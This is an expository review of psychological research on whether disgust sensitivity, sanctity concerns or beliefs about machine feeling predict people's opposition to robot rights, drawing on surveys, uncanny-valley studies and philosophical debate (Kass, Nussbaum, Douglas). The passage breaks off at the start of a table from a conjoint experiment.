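# Disgust sensitivity and sanctity concerns as predictors of opposing robot rights

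## Robot rights, disgust and sanctity: the terms and how they are measured

Robot rights are legal or moral protections that a robot or other AI system would hold for its own sake, rather than for its owner's. The idea has already made small appearances in public life. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, list several, among them a robot named Sophia that became a citizen of Saudi Arabia in 2017 and a European Parliament resolution of the same year suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". Public support is limited. When Martínez and Winter surveyed adults in the United States, only about a third were likely to favour personhood and legal standing even for an AI that could feel, according to the editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?*

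Suppose a pollster asks a woman whether a robot should have a right not to be destroyed, and she says no, because that would be "just wrong". She may think that a robot feels nothing, so destroying it harms no one. Or she may find the idea of a machine with rights impure or degrading. Evidence that the robot can suffer ought to change her mind in the first case, but it may make no difference in the second.

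Surveys about robot rights do not always let people cite both beliefs about robot minds and feelings of disgust. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) presented 439 people with 20 possible rights and 21 reasons for granting them. The researchers adapted most of the rights from human-rights treaties, so that the right to food became a right to recharge and the right to health a right to updates and maintenance. Respondents were more willing to grant these than a right to vote or to own property, and their willingness was related to the capacities they believed robots have or will have. But all 21 reasons were in favour of rights: for example, that robots can feel pain, use language or look human, or that granting rights would be convenient. Respondents could not select objections such as "unnatural" or "degrading", so the survey could detect the influence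 of beliefs about robot minds but had little ability to detect that of disgust.

Moral consideration means counting a being's interests when deciding how to treat it, and a being that receives it is a moral patient. A right is only one form of moral consideration. Someone can think it wrong to torment a robot dog without wanting a law against it. Conversely, companies have legal rights to own property and sign contracts, although nobody supposes that a company suffers, and these rights serve human interests. A robot could also hold legal rights that serve human interests rather than its own.

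Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to something. Psychologists usually divide these capacities into experience (feeling pain, fear or pleasure) and agency (thinking, planning and acting). People can credit a machine with a lot of agency but no experience. For example, a satellite navigation system plans routes, but few drivers think it has feelings. Experience seems to matter more for moral consideration. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites research linking perceived sentience to moral concern among laypeople. It also raises the possibility that people will withhold concern from an AI they believe is sentient, as many do with animals. Doubting that robots can feel may therefore be enough to make someone oppose robot rights, but people who believe robots can feel may oppose them too.

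### Sanctity and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The impurity explanation draws on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Haidt and Joseph proposed in 2004 to explain moral disagreement between and within cultures. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, lists the theory's five original "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The first two centre on protecting individuals and the other three on holding groups together. Sanctity, which many studies call purity, concerns degradation, the body and the sacred. Proponents trace it to the avoidance of disease, though critics dispute whether it is a distinct kind of moral concern. Sanctity is a candidate explanation for opposition to robot rights because an act can violate it without harming anyone. A person could therefore reject robot rights on these grounds without being able to name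 anyone the rights would hurt.

Most of the research measures sanctity with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008). *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) later presented the evidence supporting it. The questionnaire has 30 scored items, six for each moral foundation. For half of the items, people rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, and for the other half they rate how much they agree with a statement. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, so sanctity scores can range from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 12.6 on sanctity and 20.2 on care.

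The statements on the sanctity subscale include "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" and "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural". People also rate the relevance of considerations such as whether someone violated standards of purity and decency, and whether God would approve. None of these items mentions machines, but a person who dislikes artificial things in general will probably agree that unnatural acts are wrong. This makes the measure uncomfortably similar to the opposition researchers use it to predict. Two of the six items also contain the word "disgusting", so the wording alone produces some correlation between sanctity and any disgust scale.

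The subscale's items also do not always correlate well with one another. Researchers check this with Cronbach's alpha, a number that approaches 1 when people who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the rest; the usual minimum is about 0.70. Atari and colleagues note that the original questionnaire often falls below this, especially in diverse samples. One reanalysis, *Remapping the foundations of morality*, splits the subscale in two. Low reliability adds noise that tends to hide real associations, so a weak result for sanctity may reflect poor measurement.

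Atari and colleagues wrote a replacement, the MFQ-2, and tested it in 25 populations. None of its six sanctity items uses the word "disgusting". One describes the body as a temple, and another is that people should use natural medicines rather than chemically identical human-made ones. Someone who agrees with the medicine item prefers the natural version even though the substance is the same, and that preference might well extend to minds. The two versions of the questionnaire therefore measure slightly different things under the same name.

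### Disgust as a trait, a feeling and a word

Disgust sensitivity is a stable tendency to feel disgust easily. It differs from the disgust a person feels at a particular thing, since a nurse who is hard to disgust may still recoil from a lifelike robot. Both differ from use of the word "disgusting", which people apply to bankers' bonuses and political speeches without seeming nauseated, so a study that finds one of the three has not necessarily found the others.

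A common measure of disgust sensitivity is the Three-Domain Disgust Scale, which Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius introduced in *Microbes, Mating, and Morality* (2009). They argued that disgust evolved to solve three separate problems: avoiding infection, avoiding sexual partners who could harm one's reproductive success, and avoiding people who break social rules. The scale has seven items for each, rated from 0 (not at all disgusting) to 6 (extremely disgusting). Examples are "Stepping on dog poop" for pathogen disgust, "Hearing two strangers having sex" for sexual disgust and "Shoplifting a candy bar from a convenience store" for moral disgust. In the first of their four studies, with 160 students, the three kinds of sensitivity correlated only modestly, between .26 and .41 (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association). Women scored higher than men on all three, by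 about a third of a standard deviation for pathogen and moral disgust and by more than a whole one for sexual disgust. An apparent link between disgust and views on sex robots could therefore easily reflect gender differences unless researchers control for gender.

An older instrument, the 25-item Disgust Scale-Revised, leaves out sex and morality. Tybur and colleagues argue that several of its items measure creepiness more than disgust, such as one about reluctance to walk through a graveyard. Many people find humanlike machines eerie, so a correlation between scores on this scale and dislike of robots might have little to do with contamination.

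The moral part of the Three-Domain scale is disputed. Some psychologists hold that people call theft or fraud disgusting only for rhetorical effect. Tybur and colleagues reply that brain scans show overlapping activity for pathogens, incest and ordinary wrongdoing. The overlap is suggestive, but the regions they cite include the amygdala, which also responds to many things other than disgust. Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of sex robots*, used 13 statements to measure how harshly people condemn a brothel client's actions. The statement calling the action disgusting tracked the scale as a whole about as closely as the one calling it wrong. In a questionnaire of this kind, "disgusting" works as one more term of condemnation, so a high score does not establish that anyone felt sick.

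### How disgust, sanctity and rejection connect in one study

Research on attitudes toward human groups offers a model of how disgust sensitivity, sanctity concerns and opposition to robot rights might be related. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *The Association Between Disgust Sensitivity and Negative Attitudes Toward Homosexuality*, surveyed 452 heterosexual undergraduates in China, 355 of them women. The students completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the Disgust Scale-Revised and a 20-item scale of attitudes toward lesbians and gay men, scored from 0 to 80, where higher scores mean more negative attitudes. Disgust sensitivity correlated at .25 with negative attitudes and at .26 with sanctity, and sanctity correlated at .40 with negative attitudes.

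Wang and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between people who differ on some predictor. Their coefficient for disgust sensitivity was 0.29, so a student one point higher on the disgust scale scored on average 0.29 points higher on the attitude scale. Whether a coefficient is large depends on the units. A typical gap between students on the disgust scale, one standard deviation, was 13.6 points, which corresponds to a difference in attitudes of about four points out of 80.

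That estimate already controlled for gender, meaning that it compared people of the same gender. In this sample, men were less easily disgusted than women but held more negative attitudes once the other predictors were held constant, so ignoring gender would have made the association with disgust look weaker than it was. More often, a control shrinks an association. Respect for authority on its own correlated with negative attitudes at .17, but it overlapped heavily with sanctity. With both in the model, the coefficient for authority was −0.30, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.67 to 0.07. Because that interval includes zero, the study gives no good evidence that authority adds anything beyond sanctity. The association with sanctity could shrink in the same way in a study of robots that controls for political views or beliefs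 about robot minds.

The main claim of the paper concerns mediation, the idea that one variable is connected to another by way of a third. The calculation has three steps:

1. A regression of sanctity on disgust sensitivity gives 0.08 points of sanctity per point of disgust.
2. A regression of attitudes on disgust, sanctity and authority together gives 1.50 points of negative attitude per point of sanctity, with 0.18 left over for disgust itself.
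3. The product of 0.08 and 1.50 is 0.12, the indirect association through sanctity.

Wang and colleagues estimated this indirect part at 42.2% of the total. They measured its uncertainty by drawing 10,000 resamples from their data, which gave an interval of 0.07 to 0.18, excluding zero.

The students answered every question in a single session, so the correlations cannot establish that squeamish people come to value purity and then turn against gay people. The same correlations could arise if people who already disapprove of homosexuality adopt purity as a justification, or if a traditional upbringing fosters all three. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other directions and causes remain possible. Resampling cannot rule these out, because it tests whether the product differs from zero and assumes the order of the steps. The measures are also weak, since alpha for sanctity was only 0.51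 and the items that mention disgust may inflate the first step. The basic association between disgust and prejudice is better supported. A meta-analysis of 17 studies that the paper cites found a moderate relation between disgust sensitivity and prejudice toward gay men.

The analogy with robots is limited because nobody doubts that gay people can feel, so disbelief in their minds was never a serious rival explanation for the students' attitudes. Disbelief in robots' minds is the leading rival explanation for opposition to robot rights, and a study that measures sanctity concerns but not mind perception cannot separate the two explanations.

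Koverola and colleagues illustrate the remaining statistical tool, the interaction. They gave 260 visitors to a Helsinki library a story about someone who pays for sex in a brothel, and varied whether the worker was a human or a robot. With the other moral foundations in the model, each extra point of sanctity was associated with 0.51 points more condemnation of the client's actions, both on seven-point scales. This slope was similar for human and robot workers. People high in sanctity may therefore have been objecting to paying for sex in a brothel, and the coefficient gives little reason to think they were objecting to the robot in particular.

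Two predictors interact when the slope for one changes with the value of the other. For condemnation of the purchase itself, pathogen disgust interacted with the kind of worker (human or robot), with a coefficient of −0.58. This coefficient is a difference between slopes, and its sign depends on which condition the researchers chose as the baseline, so interpreting it requires looking at the slopes themselves. People higher in pathogen disgust condemned the purchase more harshly when a married client paid a human. Pathogen disgust did not reliably predict condemnation in the other conditions, including both with robots. To show that disgust matters especially for machines, a study would need to find the opposite interaction, in which disgust predicts condemnation more strongly for robots than for humans.

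### Few tests of robot rights themselves

There is little direct evidence on whether disgust sensitivity and sanctity concerns predict opposition to robot rights. Harris and Anthis found 294 scholarly items on the moral consideration of artificial entities, only 20 of them led by psychologists. De Graaf and colleagues believed their survey was the first on laypeople's views about granting robots rights, but it included no disgust or sanctity scale. No published study appears to regress support for robot rights on both disgust sensitivity and sanctity concerns.

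Much of the evidence therefore concerns related judgments. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied judgments fairly close to support for robot rights. They showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating robots and measured moral foundations, anger and social distance. The robot's human likeness determined whether people gave it moral consideration, while their moral foundations shaped how they reasoned about it. But people who are angry when someone kicks a robot may be angry at the kicker, and they need not support robot rights. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports six studies of bias against humanlike robots, with outcomes such as moral concern, comfort in their company and the denial of human traits. Discomfort is an even poorer guide to views on rights, since people routinely accept legal protection for animals they would not want in the house. Condemnation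 of sex robots is less relevant still, because people are judging the human client, and someone can think the client depraved and still want the robot protected from abuse.

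## The view that opposition defends the boundary between human and machine

One explanation of opposition to robot rights starts from the idea that people ordinarily think of humans and machines as different kinds of thing. A machine with a face, a voice and a claim to legal protection has features of both. This makes it a category violation, meaning something that fits two categories people keep separate or that crosses from one to the other. A person who copied her mind to a computer would also be a category violation, because she would cross from human to machine. The argument from category violation to opposing robot rights has five steps.

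1. People divide the world into kinds, and many moral rules depend on the divisions. You can own a machine but not a person.
2. Things that straddle two kinds feel polluting or dangerous, even when they harm nobody.
3. Disgust and sanctity concerns guard the divisions. Disgust makes people recoil from whatever straddles a line, and sanctity turns the recoil into a judgment that the thing is wrong.
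4. Rights mark a being as belonging on the human side, so granting them to a machine moves it across the line.
5. People with strong disgust and sanctity concerns will therefore tend to oppose robot rights, whatever they believe about robots' feelings.

One objection to step 4 is that laws against cruelty protect animals for their own sake without erasing the boundary between animals and humans. The argument is stronger for rights that only humans now hold, such as voting or marrying, than for a right not to be smashed.

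### Douglas on pollution

The idea that things that straddle categories feel polluting comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt in *Purity and Danger* (1966) as matter out of place. The same shoes are fine on the floor but dirty on the dinner table. Her best-known example is the list of unclean animals in Leviticus, which permits eating land animals that both have cloven hooves and chew the cud. Pigs have cloven hooves but do not chew the cud, and Douglas argued that this misfit, rather than any disease in pork, made them unclean. She later revised her reading of Leviticus, but the general claim remained in use. A humanlike robot resembles the pig in that it has some marks of a person, such as speech and a face, but lacks others, such as birth and a living body.

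But Douglas did not think anomalies always cause revulsion. She reported that the Nuer of what is now South Sudan treated severely deformed newborns as baby hippopotamuses accidentally born to humans, and laid them in the river. The Lele of the Congo revered the pangolin, a scaly mammal that climbs trees, and initiates ate it in a solemn rite. If she was right, a society could give humanlike machines their own category, or even venerate them. Step 2 therefore describes at most a tendency, and it needs evidence that people actually respond to machines with disgust.

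### Kass and Nussbaum on the authority of repugnance

People may recoil from machines that blur the line between human and machine. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist who later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, gave the best-known argument that such feelings deserve consideration, though he was writing about human cloning. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) expanded an essay he had published the year before, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe. Kass complained that technology was blurring "once-given natural boundaries" and argued that cloning would decide whether children are "made rather than begotten". He thought bioethicists missed what was at stake because they asked only about compassion, regulation and autonomy.

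Kass wrote that in crucial cases, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". In the same passage, which Econlib (2009) reproduces, he asked whether anyone can fully justify the horror people feel at father-daughter incest (even with consent), mutilating a corpse or eating human flesh. He denied that being unable to justify the horror fully makes it suspect. He also conceded, as Commonweal notes, that repugnance by itself is "not an argument". In a later interview, which appears in The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, he called it "some kind of wake-up call".

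The reasoning applies easily to robots. The woman who told the pollster that a right for robots would be "just wrong" might be perceiving a real boundary that she cannot put into words. Kass's contrast even fits robots better than clones, because a cloned child would still grow in a womb and be human, while every part of a robot is made.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust has a terrible record as a guide to moral boundaries. Antisemites portrayed Jews as slimy and diseased, upper-caste Hindus treated Dalits as polluting, and opponents of gay rights dwelt on bodily fluids. The people who felt this disgust would have said they were perceiving something real. Nussbaum's explanation is that corpses, excrement and other basic objects of disgust remind people that they are animals who will decay, and people gain some distance from their own animality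 by projecting the properties of these objects onto a group beneath them. She concludes that disgust is no basis for law. She considers anger more trustworthy because an angry person claims that someone has done harm, and others can check the claim. BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* summarises a broader complaint by critics of the "yuck factor", that public policy should rest on reason and that disgust is an evolved response to quite different dangers.

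Kass could reply that disgust can be a useful warning even if it is sometimes mistaken, so its errors show only that it needs checking. His concession that repugnance is not an argument already allows for that. He could also separate disgust at a practice from disgust at people, since someone can find cloning repugnant and still treat a cloned child with full respect. But disgust at a practice can still harm the people who engage in it, as it did when men were imprisoned because of disgust at sex between men. Kass's list of horrors is harder to dismiss. Nussbaum can explain most of it by harm, but mutilating the corpse of someone with no relatives and no known wishes still seems wrong to many people who cannot name a victim.

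None of these replies offers a way to distinguish wise repugnance from the bigoted kind. If we need reasons to tell them apart, the repugnance itself adds little. Even a critic who shares Kass's respect for moral emotion complains that Kass almost never develops his arguments clearly (*Kaebnick on Leon Kass's Humean Morality*, Darwinian Conservatism, 2008). One relevant reason is that disgust at Jews and Dalits wronged people who could suffer from it. Whether disgust at robots could wrong anyone in that way depends largely on whether robots can suffer, a question opponents avoided by appealing to repugnance.

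The psychological claim survives this dispute, because repugnance could cause opposition to robot rights whether or not it is wise.

### How people imagine a robot being wronged

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) surveyed 442 people in the United States online, in a sample that roughly matched the national population in sex, race, age and politics. Each participant watched a video of one of three robots introducing itself as "Ray": a humanlike robot with a projected female face, a six-legged robot resembling a spider, or a stationary machine with one eye. Participants then wrote three short stories about humans treating a robot well or badly, each in response to a prompt based on a moral foundation (the usual five, plus liberty). Banks grouped what they wrote into themes and counted mentions, so a single story could count more than once.

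In response to the purity prompt, people described how a human could help keep Ray "clean, innocent, or otherwise fresh and uncontaminated". They most often described preserving Ray's body (123 mentions), for instance by cleaning it or shutting it away from the world. They also described managing its experiences (101), such as by steering it away from the seedier part of a city, and curating its information (36). Some would keep Ray off the internet and have it watch the Hallmark Channel, much as they might with a small child.

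Under degradation, the most common theme was injury (68 mentions), which included breaking the robot, graffiti, and spitting or urinating on it. Corruption came next (53), such as hacking Ray or getting it to make racist remarks for a laugh, followed by manipulating it into illegal or immoral acts (29). People can evidently apply ideas of purity to a machine, but the prompts supplied those ideas, so the stories do not show that anyone would have thought of them unprompted.

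The stories also fit the boundary view awkwardly, because humans usually contaminate the robot, Ray, whereas on that view Ray should be the contaminant. The published excerpts come closest to the boundary view when a human degrades Ray by telling it that it is unnatural.

Banks finds the boundary between human and machine mainly in other stories. Good treatment tended to place the robot on the human side, by affirming its personhood (92 mentions under care) or treating it as an equal (84 under fairness). Bad treatment put it back on the machine side, by reducing it to an object (51 under harm) or separating it from people (108 under unfairness). In one story, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks whether they mean three. Banks suggests that seeing a robot as a moral patient may depend on whether people uphold or diminish the boundary.

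This supports the first step of the argument better than the third. The pattern was clearest under care, fairness and loyalty, and Banks says the results for purity and degradation only hint at it. People may draw a line between humans and machines for reasons that have little to do with sanctity. Banks did not compare the three robots, so the paper does not show whether the humanlike one provoked more boundary-drawing. She also collected participants' own moral values, and it would have helped to analyse them in the same paper.

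### The uncanny valley and reminders of death

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until they are nearly human and look eerie. He thought affinity would recover only when a robot became indistinguishable from a healthy person, and he called the dip in affinity the uncanny valley. In *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley*, Lischetzke, Hüller and Appel confirmed the effect with morphed images in two experiments, with 226 and 336 participants.

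One explanation of the uncanny valley applies the boundary view on a small scale. The psychologist Ernst Jentsch suggested in 1906 that uncanny feelings come from uncertainty about which category a thing belongs to, especially whether it is alive. A century later, Christopher Ramey argued that a valley appears wherever a continuous scale joins two categories that people have learned to keep separate. His remedy, which resembles what the Nuer did, is for people to learn a new category, "android", after which they should stop finding androids eerie. People take longest to classify faces near the border between human and artificial, but it is unclear whether the confusion causes the dislike or merely accompanies it.

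MacDorman and Entezari (2015), in *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, tested which people feel the effect most. At least 489 undergraduates at a Midwestern US university completed nine trait scales, then watched short videos of two mechanical-looking robots, three androids and a man. They rated each figure's eeriness and warmth from −3 to +3. Participants who rated the androids as eerier and less warm counted as more sensitive to the uncanny valley. The table gives the correlations for six of the traits.

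| Trait | Android eeriness | Android warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes toward robots | .41 | −.38 |
| Animal reminder sensitivity | .34 | −.21 |
| Belief that humans and robots are distinct | .28 | −.37 |
| Anxiety | .18 | −.13 |
| Religious fundamentalism | .12 | −.24 |
| Belief that androids differ from other robots | −.03 | .26 |

The eight-item animal reminder subscale of the Disgust Scale-Revised measures how much people mind reminders of the mortal body, such as touching a corpse, watching someone remove a glass eye or seeing a human hand in a jar. Its correlation of .34 with eeriness is the best evidence in the study that a disgust-related trait predicts reactions to humanlike machines. Women scored higher on this trait than men and found the androids eerier, but the published figures imply that holding gender constant would lower the correlation only to about .32.

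The scale does not measure disgust alone. Only three of its items mention disgust, and MacDorman and Entezari think that it also measures fear. Two of the androids had the backs of their skulls open with wires showing, and the third protested as someone hurt her arm, so a student who cannot bear to see a preserved hand may simply have been reacting to what looked like injured bodies. Using androids with intact heads would help to separate that reaction from a dislike of things that are half human.

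The two beliefs about categories predicted eeriness less well. People who saw humans and robots as sharply distinct found the androids eerier, as the boundary view predicts. But when MacDorman and Entezari fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together, the direct path from this belief to eeriness was only .14 and not quite significant (p = .066), while animal reminder sensitivity kept its direct association with eeriness. People who had a separate category for androids saw them as warmer but found them no less eerie, contrary to Ramey's proposal that such a category would reduce the eeriness.

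MacDorman and Entezari conclude that confusion between categories cannot by itself explain why androids seem macabre rather than merely odd. They suspect that older systems for avoiding threats, including disgust and fear, are at work. This supports the claim that disgust matters but counts against the claim that it matters because it guards a category. A proponent of the boundary view could point to the correlation between belief in distinctness and warmth, which was one of the largest. Coldness toward a machine may well be closer than eeriness to denying it rights, but the study did not measure views on rights.

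Later work leaves the size of the disgust effect uncertain. *Domain-general and -specific individual difference predictors of an uncanny valley* (Diel and Lewis, 2024) found that disgust sensitivity predicted how uncanny some of the stimuli seemed to people. Fear of clowns, who are fully human, predicted reactions to androids as well as to clowns and to distorted faces and bodies. *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity* (Burleigh, 2015) warned that group-level analyses can hide quite different patterns of response among individuals, some of whom may not experience an uncanny valley at all.

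### Aversion to playing God

The boundary in these studies is between humans and machines. People also object to humans taking over work that they think belongs to God or nature, and building something like a person is an old example. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) connects this objection to sanctity, because classic descriptions of the purity code include respect for "the natural order of things". *Playing God* (Simons, 2022) treats the objection as a symbolic argument rather than a prediction that the technology will do damage.

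In the first of their studies, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans, amounts to playing God. Another 82 rated how morally acceptable the procedures were. Procedures rated more like playing God tended to be rated less acceptable, with a correlation of −.50. Using separate groups keeps people from inflating the correlation by trying to make their own answers agree. But with only 19 procedures, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −.78 and −.06.

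In a second study, 365 people made both judgments about four technologies. The correlations were −.45 for genetically modified organisms, −.43 for childhood vaccination, −.25 for autonomous military drones and −.17 for technologies that warm the climate. Drones are the only machines on the list, and people can object to their missiles for reasons unrelated to the natural order.

Waytz and Young then wrote a seven-item scale of aversion to playing God, with statements such as "decisions about life and death are better left to God than to humans". Among 304 people, those with higher scores gave less money to the National Science Foundation in a budgeting task (β = −.30, a coefficient in standard deviations). They gave more to the Department of Defense (β = .21), so the scale does not measure general disapproval. When donations were real, higher scorers gave less to a charity developing genetically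 modified rice, relative to one fighting the same vitamin deficiency by other means, but this association was weaker (β = −.13) and no longer significant after controlling for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

In the study most relevant to robots, Waytz and Young described to 494 participants an established medical procedure with known risks and a new one that reduced them. Participants rated the new procedure as more like playing God and slightly less acceptable, at 5.08 against 5.26 on a seven-point scale. The gap in acceptability is small, but people weighing only harms should have favored the new procedure. A later study with 903 people repeated the comparison and added another about sentencing drug offenders. Participants found new sentencing practices more acceptable than old ones, so dislike of novelty alone cannot explain the lower rating for the new medical procedure.

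The final experiment tested for a causal effect. People who first recalled a time when they or someone else played God rated the 19 procedures as more acceptable than people who recalled making a meal, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. However, Waytz and Young excluded anyone who could not think of an example, which left 217 and 208 people in the two recall groups and 318 in the control group. Those excluded may have been the people most uncomfortable with the idea, and losing them would raise the recall groups' average ratings. According to the paper, supplementary analyses show that the imbalance does not account for the effect. Even so, an experiment that makes playing God seem more ordinary does not show that disgust drives the aversion.

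None of the seven studies asked about robot rights, and objecting to the creation of a being is very different from objecting to its protection. Someone can condemn Victor Frankenstein for animating his creature and still think he owes it a decent life, so aversion to playing God should predict opposition to building humanlike machines more strongly than opposition to protecting those that already exist.

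### What the boundary view predicts

The view makes a prediction that researchers could test with an ordinary survey. They would measure sanctity, disgust sensitivity, beliefs about machine feeling and opposition to robot rights in the same people, and estimate

opposition = a + b₁ × sanctity + b₂ × disgust sensitivity + b₃ × belief that machines can feel + error.

If opposition defends the boundary between human and machine, people with stronger sanctity concerns and people who are more easily disgusted should be more opposed to robot rights, even among those who agree about what a robot can feel. This means b₁ and b₂ should be positive even when the equation includes the belief about feeling.

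The result could mislead in either direction. A crude question about machine feeling would miss real differences in belief, and sanctity could then appear to matter only because it correlates with those differences. But someone who finds a humanlike robot revolting may decide for that reason that it feels nothing, in which case controlling for that belief would hide part of disgust's effect. Douglas explains pollution in terms of classification rather than germs, so a null result on a pathogen disgust scale would count against the view less than a null result for sanctity.

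The view also predicts that more humanlike machines should provoke more opposition, and that opposition should rise more steeply with sanctity concerns and disgust sensitivity for these machines than for a plain industrial arm. Human distinctiveness threat, the sense that such machines undermine what makes humans special, also predicts more opposition to humanlike machines. Studies that Banks reviews give some reason for doubt, because they found more empathy for humanlike robots than for machinelike ones. People can feel both empathy and aversion, but if empathy has the stronger effect, human likeness will increase support for rights.

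If a machine violates the boundary by looking human, aversion should peak for machines that look almost human and fall again for perfect copies. If it violates the boundary by blurring the two categories, a perfect copy that everyone knows to be a machine is a worse violation than an imperfect one, and a faceless chatbot that pleads for its rights may also be a violation. Grundke et al. (2024) take up the proposal that aversion also grows when a machine's mental abilities seem too human. Here the boundary view conflicts most sharply with the idea that opponents simply doubt that machines can feel, because convincing them that a robot can suffer might make it seem a worse violation and harden their opposition.

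## The view that opposition follows from beliefs about what machines can feel

People may oppose robot rights simply because they think robots can't feel and so can't be harmed. A right that a robot holds for its own sake protects the robot's interests, and on this view a thing that feels nothing has no interests. Disgust isn't needed to explain why washing machines have no rights, or why cruelty laws cover dogs but not clocks. Scholars tend to reason the same way. Harris and Anthis found that writers on the moral consideration of artificial entities seem to invoke sentience or consciousness more often than criteria such as autonomy, rationality or dignity.

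The explanation can also account for opposition without appealing to disgust. Someone convinced that a robot feels nothing may find it disgusting too, but she would probably oppose robot rights even if she did not.

### Agency without experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a family dog, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Each survey asked one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, about all 78 pairs. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys, which covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments.

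They then looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters, and two dimensions explained 97% of the variance. One, Experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. The other, Agency, included self-control, morality, memory, planning and three others. According to Theriault and Young (2014), people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but as less able to feel pain or fear. People see a baby in roughly the opposite way.

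In one of the personal judgments, participants chose which character it would be more painful to harm. Across the 13 characters, their answers correlated at .85 with experience and only .26 with agency. The pattern reversed when they chose which character more deserved punishment for causing a death, with correlations of .82 for agency and .22 for experience. Gray and colleagues concluded that agency goes with responsibility, while experience goes with being a moral patient and therefore with rights. The connection makes sense because a being can be wronged only if things can go badly for it, and pain and fear are the clearest examples. Losing a game, for instance, is not bad for a chess program unless the program minds losing.

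These correlations come from ratings of 13 characters, only one of them a robot, and none of the questions mentioned rights. The question about harm asked how painful the act would be for the respondent. A question about which character to save from destruction comes closer to a right not to be destroyed, and its answers correlated with both dimensions. People may therefore grant a robot some protection because of its agency, even if they think it feels nothing. Kurt Gray went further in Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), saying that beliefs about abortion and torture "rest on" perceptions of mind. The correlations fit that claim, but they also fit the reverse, that people decide what they may do to a being and then adjust their view of its mind to match.

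Later researchers have disputed the number of dimensions. De Graaf and colleagues cite work that failed to reproduce agency as a single dimension and a series of studies that found between three and five dimensions. The newer scheme still separates feeling from thinking, the distinction that matters for robot rights.

### Which rights people grant, and what they believe about robots

De Graaf and colleagues asked people from the United States, Europe and Asia directly about 20 rights for robots, which fell mostly into two groups. One group concerned a robot's working needs, such as energy, updates and processing data, but also included a fair trial and freedom from abuse. Support for these rights averaged 5.02 on a seven-point scale from opposing to favouring. The other group, which included voting, standing for office, owning property, fair wages and not being terminated indefinitely, averaged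 3.47.

About 80% of respondents agreed that robots should receive updates, have access to energy, process the data they collect and not be abused. De Graaf and colleagues caution that people may have read some of these as operational requirements, and the ban on abuse as a ban on damaging someone's property. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, needs electricity whether or not it has rights. The right not to be terminated is harder to interpret as an operational requirement, and it was among the less popular rights.

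Respondents also rated what future robots will be able to do. They were confident that robots would interact with their surroundings (5.77), less sure that they would think (4.02) and doubtful that they would feel (2.67). The researchers then sorted people into three clusters by their answers about rights and the reasons for granting them. The compassion reasons in the table are mostly about feeling or conscience, such as robots being able to suffer pain or love people. Respondents rated how convincing each reason for granting rights would be if robots had the capacity it describes.

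| Average rating | Most favourable (99 people) | Middle (245) | Least favourable (93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots will feel | 3.97 | 2.53 | 1.65 |
| Belief that robots will think | 5.12 | 3.93 | 3.10 |
| Compassion reasons convincing | 5.96 | 4.90 | 2.47 |
| Rights tied to working needs | 6.21 | 5.19 | 3.32 |
| Sociopolitical rights | 5.31 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

The middle cluster, more than half the sample, fits the mind-belief view. These people doubted that robots will feel, but when asked to suppose that robots do, they considered it a fairly good reason for rights. Within this cluster, belief in robot feeling was the only predictor of support for sociopolitical rights that the regression kept (β = .44), and it explained 19% of the variance.

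Belief in robot feeling was a weaker predictor in a study by De Graaf and colleagues, who ran six regressions, one for each combination of cluster and group of rights. The regressions explained between 14% and 41% of the variance, and belief in robot feeling remained a predictor in only one. In the most and least favourable clusters, belief that robots will think predicted attitudes to sociopolitical rights instead.

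However, the method probably understates the role of beliefs about robot feeling. Stepwise regression keeps the predictor that fits best and tends to drop others that overlap with it, and people who expect robots to feel usually expect them to think. The researchers had also sorted respondents into clusters based partly on their answers about rights, so people within a cluster differed less in the attitudes the regressions were meant to explain. The differences between the clusters' averages alone would produce a correlation of about .4 between belief in robot feeling and support for sociopolitical rights.

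### A humanlike body in a conjoint experiment

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, varied the machines themselves using a conjoint design, a method common in marketing. A phone company, for example, might show customers pairs of phones with randomly chosen prices, screens and batteries, then work out from their choices how much each feature matters. Because the features are chosen at random, a preference for large screens cannot be due to large screens coming with better batteries.

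In this experiment, 1,163 people in the United States read side-by-side descriptions of two artificial beings and chose which would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 such choices, and each description gave seven of 11 features. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a being, averaged over the other features. For most features, it compares "to a great extent" with "not at all".

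| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
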